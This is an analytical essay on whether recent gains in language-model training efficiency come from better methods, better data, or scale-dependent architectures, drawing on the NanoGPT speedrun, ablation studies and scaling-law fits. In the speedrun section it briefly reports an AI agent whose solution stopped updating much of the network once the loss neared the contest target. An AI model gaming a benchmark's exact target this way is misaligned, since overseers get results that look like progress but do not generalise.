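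The gain can't have come from new training digits, so it supports the view that methods matter. It also shows that methods include much more than architecture. Someone who compared the published 1989 result with a recent network would probably credit the new architecture with improvements that the old one could have had too. When Karpathy tried a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as the 1989 network, it performed badly, so the gain at that size did not come from the newest architecture.

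Hernandez and Brown's comparisons outside image recognition have weaker controls. They estimate that the transformer matched an earlier English-to-French translation system three years later with 61 times less compute. The benchmark rules for translation do not restrict training data, so later entries could improve by finding better text.

### Nine months in vision and eight in language

Compute requirements halved about every nine months in vision, where many models shared one training set, and about every eight months in language, where the training text kept changing. The similar rates could be read as evidence that the changes in text made little difference, because if methods alone produced the progress in vision, they could also have produced nearly all of the progress in language.

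The two estimates have less in common than their halving times suggest:

| | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 124 models, 2012 to about 2022 | About 231 models, 2012 to 2023 |
| Task | Labelling photographs | Predicting the next token |
| Outcome | Share of first guesses that are right | Loss on fixed text |
| Training data | 1.28 million standard photographs, sometimes with a larger outside set | Many different corpora |
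| Side of the equation with most progress | Compute | Data |
| Halving time | 9 months | 8.4 months |
| 95% interval | 4 to 25 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |

The periods are similar, but the width of the intervals is enough to defeat the argument. Suppose methods in language really did improve at the same speed as methods in vision, and better text supplied the rest of the 8.4-month rate. Since rates of progress add up, the share left for text is 1 − 8.4/h, where h is the halving time from vision in months:

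| Halving time taken from vision | Share of language progress left for better text |
|---|---|
| 4 months | Below zero |
| 9 months | 7% |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 48% |
| 25 months | 66% |

So with the same argument, one can attribute almost none or most of the progress to text, depending on which vision estimate one uses. Allowing for the uncertainty in the 8.4-month estimate would widen the range.

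Methods also do not necessarily improve equally fast for different tasks. Hernandez and Brown's figures give a halving time of 16 months for image recognition but 6 months for translation. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms across computer science, in which around half of the algorithm families had hardly improved.

The vision and language equations also measure different things. The vision equation measures how much less compute is needed to reach a given accuracy, including savings from fewer passes over the photographs, which are central to the vision results. The main version of the language equation uses the number of parameters and the number of stored tokens as inputs. A method that needs fewer passes over the text changes neither input, so it doesn't directly affect the language estimate.

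A fixed training set may change how fast methods improve. Researchers who can't change the photographs put all their effort into methods, while language researchers could divide theirs between methods and text. Vision methods could therefore improve faster than language methods.

The vision results show that large savings in compute are possible without new data, so fast progress in language isn't by itself evidence that the training text improved.

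### A race to train GPT-2

For language models, the closest equivalent to ImageNet's fixed training set is a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants try to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 nats as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The training text and the test text both come from FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages. Contestants can change almost anything about the model and its training, but they must use the same streams of tokens and submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck.

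The starting point was Karpathy's 2024 replication of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. By early 2025, contestants needed 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens to reach the same loss. Because the text was the same, this roughly 14-fold reduction in tokens is a clear gain in data efficiency.

The record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within about three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. METR (2026) reported a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026, and Wang (2026) reported 77.34 seconds in June. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 on 28 October 2026.

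| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 85.56 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.34 seconds |
| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds |

That is a 400-fold improvement in 29 months, or a halving every 3.4 months. The contest began in 2024 with a design from 2019, so contestants could start by adding improvements that other researchers had already found. This rate therefore doesn't measure how fast the whole field improves.

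METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, substantial adaptations of existing work by 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, the techniques taken directly account for more than half of the gain.

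In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach allows for this by spreading the reduction in compute over the seven years since GPT-2. This gives a reduction of 1.61-fold a year, so the compute needed halves about every 17 months. The calculation predates the jump to 6.7 seconds.

This is close to the 16 and 17 months that Hernandez and Brown measured on ImageNet, and much slower than the language regression's 8.4 months. Better text could explain the difference, but so could the size of the contest's model, because innovations that help only in larger training runs would not show up with 124 million parameters.

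### Seconds and operations

The contest measures time, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress measure operations. Training time is the number of operations divided by the number the chips complete per second, so contestants can win by improving either. In October 2024, upgrading to a new version of PyTorch, a standard software library, reduced the record from 13.1 minutes to 12.0. The upgrade sped up the same training but did not help the model learn more from each token. Contestants have also saved time by using less precise arithmetic and by having the chips exchange results while they keep calculating.

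The timing rules also changed after the 21st record. Jordan started counting ten previously untimed steps and banned a setting that made the code faster after a long preparation. The record time rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes with no change in the method.

How much this matters overall depends on the period. Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the operations behind each record and found that, between 2024 and early 2026, changes that didn't reduce operations contributed a factor of only about 1.1 to a total improvement of about 30-fold. The starting code was already well optimised, so contestants had little left to gain from such changes.

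Over the longer period since GPT-2's release, the difference is probably much larger. METR cites an estimate by Whitfill that training to GPT-2's level became 707 times faster on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Gundlach both estimate that the number of operations needed fell about 1.6-fold to 1.7-fold a year, or 27-fold to 41-fold over seven years. On those figures, the remaining 17-fold to 26-fold speedup came from carrying out operations faster. Gundlach gets a much smaller figure, about 2.25-fold between 2019 and 2024, from the cost of the original GPT-2 and its replication. He warns that because prices and training details are uncertain, the true value could be anywhere from negligible to fairly large.

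Records of a few seconds are even harder to interpret because, as Gundlach points out, preparing the chips and loading the text take up more of the total time as runs get shorter. He recommends counting operations and tokens in future. The contest's separate track for optimisers already counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists 3,290 steps for that track's baseline and 2,600 for the best human entry, a saving of 21% that doesn't depend on how fast the code runs.

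Brunborg's record raises a different problem, because the winning method, like the retrieval models that Ho and colleagues excluded, may scale differently from ordinary models. It uses retrieval to give the model hints based on n-grams, which are runs of consecutive tokens. This change alone made training about six times faster, more than all the previous records since the start of 2025. But a large model can learn common phrases without hints, so the hints may well help less at the scale of a commercial model.

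### What contestants can still do with the text

The rule against changing the tokens still allows some changes in how they are presented to the model. In one earlier record on Brunborg's list, contestants aligned the start of each training batch with the start of a document and lengthened the final decrease in the learning rate, which together saved 1.1%. Contestants may also give the model more preceding text during the test than it had in training, which can lower the measured loss even if training hasn't improved.

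In one case the rule excluded a real improvement. In January 2025, a contestant beat the official record by reaching the target in 2.77 minutes with a different tokeniser. Jordan kept the run off the list because it changed the tokens. The model learned no more from a given amount of text, but its vocabulary was nearly half the size, which saved parameters and operations. A contest with a fixed tokeniser excludes such gains, even though they don't come from better text.

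Contestants can also tune their methods to the exact target, as vision researchers could with ImageNet. When METR asked AI agents to improve on the March 2026 record, one agent's solution stopped updating a large part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of 3.28. The contest's maintainer judged this too brittle to accept. The agents also found some sound improvements, but the maintainer described much of their work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models.

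Some of the gains carry over to larger models. Jordan reports that the October 2024 recipe, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, against $576 for Karpathy's replication. That is a 2.5-fold saving, compared with a 3.4-fold to 3.8-fold speed-up for the small model at about the same time. Muon, an optimiser invented for the contest, has since been used to train two large Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

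The contest's training text never changes, so its results show almost none of the gain from better text. Gundlach roughly estimates that gain from replications of GPT-2 outside the contest. Karpathy matched the smallest GPT-2 on HellaSwag with fewer than 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value. The original probably processed about 100 billion tokens. Multiplying the contest's 30-fold gain by this factor of ten gives a 300-fold gain since 2019, or about 2.2-fold a year, which is closer to the language regression's rate.

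Gundlach attributes only part of the factor of ten to better text. GPT-2 was probably trained for about ten passes over its corpus, whereas the replications generally used one, and its developers didn't yet know how best to balance model size against data. He guesses that text quality alone accounted for a factor of 2 to 4, though part of that could reflect a resemblance between FineWeb-Edu and HellaSwag.

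## Two explanations for large estimates: better data and architectures that gain with scale

With the training text held fixed, the compute needed to match the smallest GPT-2 fell about 1.6-fold a year, which would compound to about 70-fold over nine years. The regression by Ho and colleagues gives 22,000-fold for nine years, and known inventions seem too small to account for the difference. Ho describes a similar puzzle in his essay for Epoch AI. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at his best guess of 10-fold a year, it should be about a million times as efficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, a different form of attention and another way of encoding word order, but otherwise the two models look fairly similar.

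One explanation is that most of the gain came from better training data. Another is that a few inventions save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so their measured benefit grew as training runs got larger.

### The case for data

The best argument for the data explanation that Ho knows of comes from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In 2025, Millidge argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data, because much of what they call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His argument has three main premises.

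Millidge first argues that few recent algorithmic changes have had a large effect. The main exceptions are mid-training, an extra stage after the bulk of pre-training, and reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's LLaMA 2 but did far better, and Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to data.

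That comparison is poorly controlled, since Qwen3 also had a larger dataset and benefited from newer reinforcement learning. A short list of inventions can still produce a large gain if the benefit of even one of them grows with compute. The periods also don't match, since Millidge is mainly describing the three years up to 2025, whereas the 22,000-fold gain ends in 2023.

The second premise is that AI companies spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes that most of it came from large AI developers. Ho adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments where models practise tasks.

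This spending is good evidence that developers expect better data to help. It is much weaker evidence of how much compute the data saves, because a company may pay a high price for a small improvement if it has no cheaper way to get one. Much of the money also buys expert answers and practice tasks for post-training, which the regression leaves out.

The third premise is that small models trained on carefully chosen or synthetic text can do very well, as Microsoft's Phi models did. Some of Phi's advantage may come from the compute used to train GPT-4, which isn't counted in Phi's training compute. But the regression's sample excludes known distilled models, so distillation can explain little of the 22,000-fold gain.

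In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes objects more broadly that better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed text, which is the outcome variable in the regression. Buying thousands of worked chemistry problems for training should raise a model's scores on chemistry exams, but it may not make the model any better at predicting a Wikipedia article about a Norwegian village.

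Millidge's own description of the data supports this objection. Recent corpora contain large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, chosen to improve the skills that benchmarks measure. Millidge expects LLaMA 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008. So Millidge could be right about benchmark scores even if data explains little of the 22,000-fold gain.

Still, "only slightly" is too strong as a general rule. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, changing only the corpus lowered WikiText loss enough to look like a 40-fold saving in compute, though probably partly because the new text was more similar to the test text. How much of the 22,000-fold gain came from data therefore depends on whether newer corpora prepared models better for Wikipedia and newspaper text, whereas developers now pay chemists and programmers for data that serves other purposes.

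### Small gains that don't multiply

The explanation based on scale comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in November 2026. They began with ablations, in which they replaced one part of a modern model with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a target loss. The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, and the target was 5.3 nats, the lowest loss that all the altered versions could reach.

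| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87-fold |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW optimiser | 1.67-fold |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word order | Rotary encoding | 1.44-fold |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU activation function | 1.17-fold |
| LayerNorm | RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 1.09-fold |
| Other learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | Under 1.05-fold |

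Normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network to keep them in a steady range. Moving it elsewhere in the network saved more compute than any other change in the table.

The savings also overlap. When the team reversed four of the changes together to recreate something like the original 2017 transformer, the separate savings implied a 3.55-fold difference from the modern version, but the actual difference was 1.33-fold. For the change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying the separate savings gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

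The likely reason is that developers tune components to work together. The AdamW optimiser, for example, belongs to a family that helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore exaggerate the total.

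The combined figures depend somewhat on the method. Reading them from individual training curves instead of fitted lines changes 1.33-fold to 2.7-fold and 7.9-fold to 5.9-fold. Either way, the tested inventions account for less than a 10-fold gain in small training runs. The team estimates from other papers that the untested inventions add less than another 10-fold gain, which brings the total to less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000.

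### A steeper line

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web corpus, C4. They fitted an equation to the lowest loss each type of model reached with a given amount of compute, C:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Older transformer: L = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

All three equations have the same minimum loss, 1.9 nats, but the transformers have larger exponents, so their loss falls faster as compute grows.

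To find the saving, set the first two losses equal. The LSTM's compute then has to grow as the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.089/0.067, or about 1.33. The saving grows as C^0.33, which is about 2.1-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The equations give these values for the older transformer:

| Transformer's compute | Loss | Compute an LSTM would need | Saving |
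|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.36 | 6.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.5-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.20 | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29-fold |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.43 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 130-fold |
| 10²² | 2.73 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300-fold |

This efficiency gain is scale-dependent, meaning its size changes with the amount of training compute. Ho and colleagues had raised a related possibility in 2024, warning that their estimate of the transformer's contribution could be too low if the transformer was what let developers use more compute productively.

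Most of the other inventions seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every scale. Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW had similar exponents, and so did older and modern transformers, at 0.089 and 0.093. Taken literally, though, even that small difference means that the modern version's advantage roughly doubles between 10¹⁵ and 10²² operations.

The other large scale-dependent gain comes from how developers divide compute between parameters and text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that the dataset should grow about as fast as the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the older advice. Their formula gives almost no waste between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, but a factor of 3.4 at 10²² and 7.3 at 10²³. The advice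 may have gone uncorrected until 2022 because it wasted little compute before training runs became very large.

The calculation uses the faulty constants from the original Chinchilla fit. Ho and colleagues' revised estimate of the saving is only a factor of 1.25 to 1.6.

Extending all these results to the largest training budgets of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTMs of 2012:

| Change | Gain |
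|---|---|
| From an LSTM to a transformer trained on the older advice | 352-fold |
| Better division of compute between parameters and text | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | About 2.6-fold |

The factors in the first two rows multiply to about 1,300, which is 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Over eleven years, 3,360-fold is about 2.1-fold a year, which means the compute needed halved every 11 months.

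### Progress without new inventions

When an architecture's advantage grows with scale, larger training runs alone can produce gains that look like a steady stream of inventions. Suppose that nobody improved on the older transformer after 2018, while the largest training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, the team's growth rate for notable models. Runs would grow from 10¹⁹ operations in 2018 to about 1.3 × 10²² in 2023, and the transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM would rise from about 130-fold to 1,400-fold.

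Comparing each year's best model with an LSTM would show 1.6-fold progress a year, or a halving time of about 18 months, while comparing it with the 2018 transformer would show none. The measured rate depends on the reference model as well as on the newer models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with growing budgets. These models' advantage over LSTMs grows every year, but the team estimates that their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2-fold.

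A high rate of progress relative to an old model could therefore continue indefinitely without anyone finding a better method than those in use today.

It's less clear how much this effect inflated the regression's estimate. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that the sample includes many models released after 2018 with different amounts of compute. If a transformer from 2022 did no better than one from 2018 with the same compute, the regression should show no progress between them.

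That would be right if the equation had the correct exponents for transformers. But the preferred equation gives LSTMs and transformers the same exponents, so its estimated benefit of scale lies between the benefits for the two architectures. Large, late transformers then do better than the equation predicts from their size, and the date coefficients can absorb the difference. Small, late models limit this error because they gain less from transformers' steeper improvement with scale, but the effect depends on how many of them are in the sample.

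The regression also shows faster progress after 2017, the year the transformer appeared, which fits the scale explanation. The halving time is similar when transformers are excluded, which is evidence against that explanation, but the estimate is too uncertain to count for much.

If most of the gain does depend on scale, progress would have been much slower with fixed compute budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) compares the two cases using figures from the first version of the study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold as budgets grew, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ operations, where the doubling time was about 13 months instead of 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

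Forethought averages the 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025, while Gundlach averages the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58-fold a year, a doubling time of 18 months. A gain that comes mostly from one invention has no natural yearly rate, so the calculated rate depends on the starting year.

### The remaining factor of 6.5

Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5, which is 19% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues name data selection as one possible source of this remainder, along with better tokenisers and many smaller inventions they didn't test. They did no experiments with different datasets, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

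Some of the gap between the large estimates and the experiments probably has nothing to do with data. The experiments by Gundlach et al. predict a 2.85-fold gain at small scale from 2019 to 2023, whereas the NanoGPT speedrun's average rate implies a 6.77-fold gain over the same period. The speedrun used the same text throughout, so better text can't explain this difference of about 2.4-fold. Gundlach et al. think some of the difference comes from tricks that work only for the speedrun's model, but that their experiments also likely missed some inventions.

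Longer contexts are another possible explanation. The experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they couldn't measure the benefit of using thousands. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that this benefit makes up 10% to 60% of yearly algorithmic progress. Most of that range is enough to account for the remaining 19% without any contribution from data.

The figure for mixture-of-experts models is also uncertain, because the team took its 2-fold gain from other papers. Forethought cites later studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total to about 11,800 and reduce the remainder to 1.9. But GPT-3 and Chinchilla were not mixture-of-experts models. If few models in the regression's sample used that architecture, the 2-fold gain shouldn't count towards the 22,000, and the remainder would be about 13.

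The remainder is the ratio of two very uncertain numbers, so it changes a lot with reasonable changes to either:

| Total gain from the regression | Gain extrapolated from experiments | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 3,360 (revised version) | 6.5-fold |
| 22,000 | 6,930 (first version) | 3.2-fold |
| 22,000 | 485 (exponents closer together) | 45-fold |
| 22,000 | 35,860 (exponents further apart) | None |
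| 7,400 (halving time of 8.4 months) | 3,360 | 2.2-fold |
| 200,000 (halving time of 6.1 months) | 3,360 | 60-fold |

The figures of 485 and 35,860 come from the team's sensitivity analysis. They changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ operations equal to the measured one. Without that restriction, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, though the extreme values imply losses that don't match the experiments.

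### Extending the lines by eight powers of ten

The total is so sensitive because the experiments were tiny. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters and the largest transformer had 29 million. At 40 training tokens per parameter, training them takes roughly 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, respectively. The 2023 budgets were about 100,000 times larger.

The LSTM's line has to extend even further, because matching a transformer trained with 10²² operations would take an LSTM about 10²⁵, eight powers of ten beyond the largest LSTM in the experiments. The fits are excellent over the measured range, with R² of at least 0.98, but that doesn't show that the lines stay straight so far outside it.

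The LSTM's exponent may also partly reflect how well researchers know how to train each type of model. The field has spent years learning to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs and acknowledges that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because it learned from connections only up to 32 tokens back, whereas the transformer could use all 128 tokens of a passage. But the transformer's advantage should be greatest on long texts, so results from 128-token passages may leave out much of it. The direction of the overall error is therefore unclear.

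### Ho's and Byrnes's judgements

Ho concludes that better data and scale-dependent inventions both play an important role, but that it isn't clear either accounts for the full size of the estimates. The scaling experiments persuade him that gains can grow with compute, but he is wary of relying on one study that extrapolates so far. The study's estimate in the version he read was 2.23-fold a year, well below his own best guess of 10-fold, partly because his guess includes post-training.

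Ho also points out that models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but a gain that appears only when training compute grows can't. New post-training methods could explain it too, so it is stronger evidence against scale as the whole explanation than for better data in particular.

Byrnes gives scale much more weight. He considers the eight-month halving time "mostly a weird artifact" of the regression's method. He thinks the transformer was a major advance and the correction to the balance between parameters and text a smaller one. Everything else in the core learning algorithm, he estimates, has probably improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. For that estimate, he allows about 3-fold for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold for five other inventions in the ablation study,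 and 2-fold for techniques the study didn't cover.

He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories, including methods that make long contexts practical, faster use of hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that he thinks don't fit well into a measure of efficiency. He is confident that better data has improved benchmark scores, since companies would hardly spend billions of dollars on it otherwise, but he doesn't know by how much.

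Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model, and his figures are rough guesses. A commenter objected that the ablations cover only a handful of inventions, and listed more than a dozen others in recent models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. One of the study's authors replied that several of the most important ones came after 2023, so they can't help explain the 22,000-fold gain. Those later inventions could still mean that Byrnes's estimate for the years up to 2026 is too low.

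Byrnes was also puzzled that the total in the first version of the study came so close to the regression's, even though the study left out long contexts. The revised total is half as large, so long contexts could account for more of the regression's total.

The same commenter offered the language model Gopher as evidence that better methods can save a lot of compute without special data. Gopher (2021) matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus had about 20 times as much text from books as the Pile, the dataset used to train the other two. Better text, better settings or undisclosed methods could each explain the result, and neither of them could show which it was from the published scores alone.

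### When data changes the slope

The two explanations are compatible. Ho notes that better data could itself change the slope of the line relating compute to performance, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues write that researchers generally expect datasets to affect the exponents. But Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on C4, so their equations describe how architectures scale on that corpus alone.

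*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives direct evidence that training data can affect the exponent. It reports that when developers filtered out text on a chosen subject, the models' loss on that subject fell more slowly as compute grew. An ordinary model therefore needed a smaller and smaller fraction of a filtered model's compute to match it. Adding useful text might have the opposite effect, though removing a subject is a much more drastic change than cleaning up a general corpus.

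The benefit of cleaner text can also shrink with scale. Mohri compared a 670-million-token sample of raw web text with five filtered versions. The raw text gave the worst results in small training runs, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on it if they trained for long enough. If the fitted trend holds for a full web archive of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would overtake one common filter at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the largest training run the study cites, so filtering should still help today, but perhaps by less than small experiments suggest. The 12.0-fold gain from text in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes from runs of 10¹⁹ operations, so the gain may be smaller in larger runs.

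Gundlach calls data a prime example of a scale-dependent innovation. The saving in tokens falls from tenfold for the smallest GPT-2 to about threefold or fourfold for the largest. Better text may help large models less, but the original small model probably also had a worse balance between parameters and tokens. He concludes that how developers used their data mattered more than its quality, at least for general language skills. For specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he is more sympathetic to the view that most progress comes from data.

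If architecture and data both affect the slope, the remainder from experiments on one corpus can be badly misleading. For example, if the saving from a better architecture grows 2.1-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and the saving from better data grows 1.5-fold, then over a thousandfold increase the two grow 9.3-fold and 3.4-fold, or 31-fold together. If the saving from data instead shrinks 1.5-fold with each tenfold increase, the combined growth is only 2.7-fold, even though the architecture is the same. An experiment that never changes the data would measure 9.3-fold in both cases.

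This example also assumes that the two savings multiply, which may not be true. Long documents are probably more useful to a model that can relate distant passages, so an LSTM might gain less from a corpus of books than a transformer would. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay makes the same point about reinforcement learning. Mathematics problems with checkable answers were of little use for reinforcement learning until developers had worked out how to train on them, and the training method is useless without the problems.

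## Models and experiments that vary the data separately

No regression on historical models separately estimates the gains from better text and better methods. Controlled experiments can, but nearly all of them vary only one of the two. An experiment from September 2026 varies both, pairing corpora from different periods with training recipes from different periods, but its largest runs used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

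A small example shows what separation takes. Suppose an old recipe on an old corpus reaches a loss of 3.40 nats, and a new recipe on a new corpus reaches 3.00. The other two combinations are the ones that history rarely supplies:

| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| New recipe | 3.25 | 3.00 |

The 3.40 and the 3.00 alone are not enough to divide the 0.40 improvement between the recipe and the corpus. Training the old recipe on the new corpus gives an improvement of 0.30, which leaves 0.10 for the recipe. But the
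split depends on which change comes first. In the fourth run, the recipe changes first and accounts for 0.15, which leaves 0.25 for the corpus.

To fill in such a table from real models, a researcher must know which corpus each model was trained on. The researcher also needs results for several recipes on the same corpus and for the same recipe on several corpora. Benchmarks with a fixed training set, such as ImageNet, provide results for only one column.

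The choice of outcome measure also matters, since a model best predicts the kind of text it learned from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives this as a reason perplexity is a poor way to compare corpora. Question-answering benchmarks avoid this direct dependence, but they favour corpora full of explanations and exam-style questions. No measure is completely neutral, so a result that holds on several kinds of test is more convincing than one from a single test.

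### A constant for every corpus

The easiest approach would be to add a fixed effect for each corpus to a regression like the one by Ho and colleagues. The date coefficient would then be estimated only from comparisons between models that share a corpus. If a 2023 model beats a 2021 model of the same size and both were trained on the Pile, better text can't be the reason. Each corpus's fixed effect would measure its average advantage, whether that came from cleaner pages, more variety or a closer resemblance to the test.

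Giving each corpus its own constant separates the effect of data from that of methods only if different methods share corpora. If only one model used a corpus, the constant fits that model exactly, so the model doesn't help estimate the other coefficients. If one developer used a corpus for a whole family of models in a single year, the family helps estimate the effect of size, but the constant combines the effects of the developer's text and its methods.

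Some open models share the Pile as training data, but most of the best-known models have their own corpora. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *DataComp-LM* that even the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, whose models anyone can download, keep their training sets private and describe them only coarsely. A researcher could fit a separate constant for each developer's undisclosed text, but this would be the same as fitting a developer effect.

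*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a cross-model regression that includes the training text. It covers 92 open transformers from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. Instead of using corpus constants, it records the share of each model's text that came from web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing.

Few developers had released their corpora, so the team also estimated the composition of the training data from the models' output. They had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages without a prompt and used a classifier to sort them by type. Among models with documented corpora, the share of web-like output correlated at 0.92 with the share of web pages in the training text.

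Liu and colleagues then predicted benchmark scores with decision trees, first from model and dataset size alone and then with the extra features. Adding these features cut the average error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. On LAMBADA, the error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. A high share of code in the training data was associated with better programming scores and worse scores on language tasks, and 15% to 25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Architectural details mattered less. After a correction for publication bias, rotary encoding of word order added about 1.5 percentage points.

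These results suggest that, among ordinary transformers, the mix of text matters more than the details of architecture. They don't show how much of the progress since 2019 came from data. Two corpora that are both 80% web pages can differ enormously in how well they were filtered, so composition doesn't measure quality. Models from one family also share most of their features, so the decision trees' predictions may partly reflect which family a model belongs to. Liu and colleagues warn that common choices of architecture and data changed over time and that their analysis can't establish causes.

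They did test two of the patterns by training 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. The effect of code largely matched the prediction. Web text's supposed harm to truthfulness was less clear, since a model trained on 50% web text scored slightly better on one measure than a model trained on 30%.

*LLMs on the Line* varies both text and architecture. The team trained a Llama-style transformer and Mamba, each with roughly 420 million parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, C4 and a version of the Pile, using two tokenisers but not every combination. They found that data determines the curve relating loss on one text to loss on another. Architecture has little effect on this curve, but a new architecture could still save a great deal of compute. If it reached the same training loss with a tenth of the compute, its models would be further along the same curve for a given amount of compute.

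### Quality scores fitted to scrambled text

Another approach is to put a number for quality into the scaling law. *Scaling Laws Revisited* proposes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

where Q is at most 1. The team treated ordinary C4 text as having a Q of 1. To make worse versions, they chose a share of the samples and replaced half the tokens in each with random ones. Scrambling a quarter of the samples gives a Q of 0.75. They did something similar with English–German sentence pairs, but replaced the tokens with blanks.

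For each task they trained one design of model at seven quality levels and three dataset sizes, with three repeats, or 63 runs in all. The fitted exponents were:

| Task | β | γ | γ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 |

D^β × Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, so effective data is D × Q^(γ/β), and how fast it shrinks as quality falls depends on the ratio γ/β in the last column. The paper takes the low values of γ to mean that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality, which doesn't follow from this formula. For predicting text, the ratio is almost exactly 1, so a billion tokens with half the samples scrambled are worth about 500 million clean tokens, as if the scrambled samples were useless. Effective data shrinks more slowly than quality only in translation, where it falls by about 38% when Q falls by half.

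The team controlled both the quality and the quantity of the data, so the experiment can separate their effects. Each task had only one model, so the effect of quality can't be separated from that of method. The team also didn't fit the law to historical corpora. Random tokens are a poor imitation of the flaws in real web text, such as spam, repeated menus and near-duplicate pages. Because C4 defines perfect quality here, a corpus better than C4 would need a Q above 1.

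For real corpora, *Scaling Laws Revisited* suggests taking a weighted sum of measurable defects, Δ, and converting it into a quality score, Q = e^(−Δ). It also discusses earlier scaling laws that measure quality by how densely texts cluster or how well they compress. Anyone with a copy of a corpus could calculate these measures. Such scores could help with historical models if researchers set the weights in separate experiments. If they chose the weights to fit the historical losses, Q would include the effect of any improvement in methods that arrived with a new corpus.

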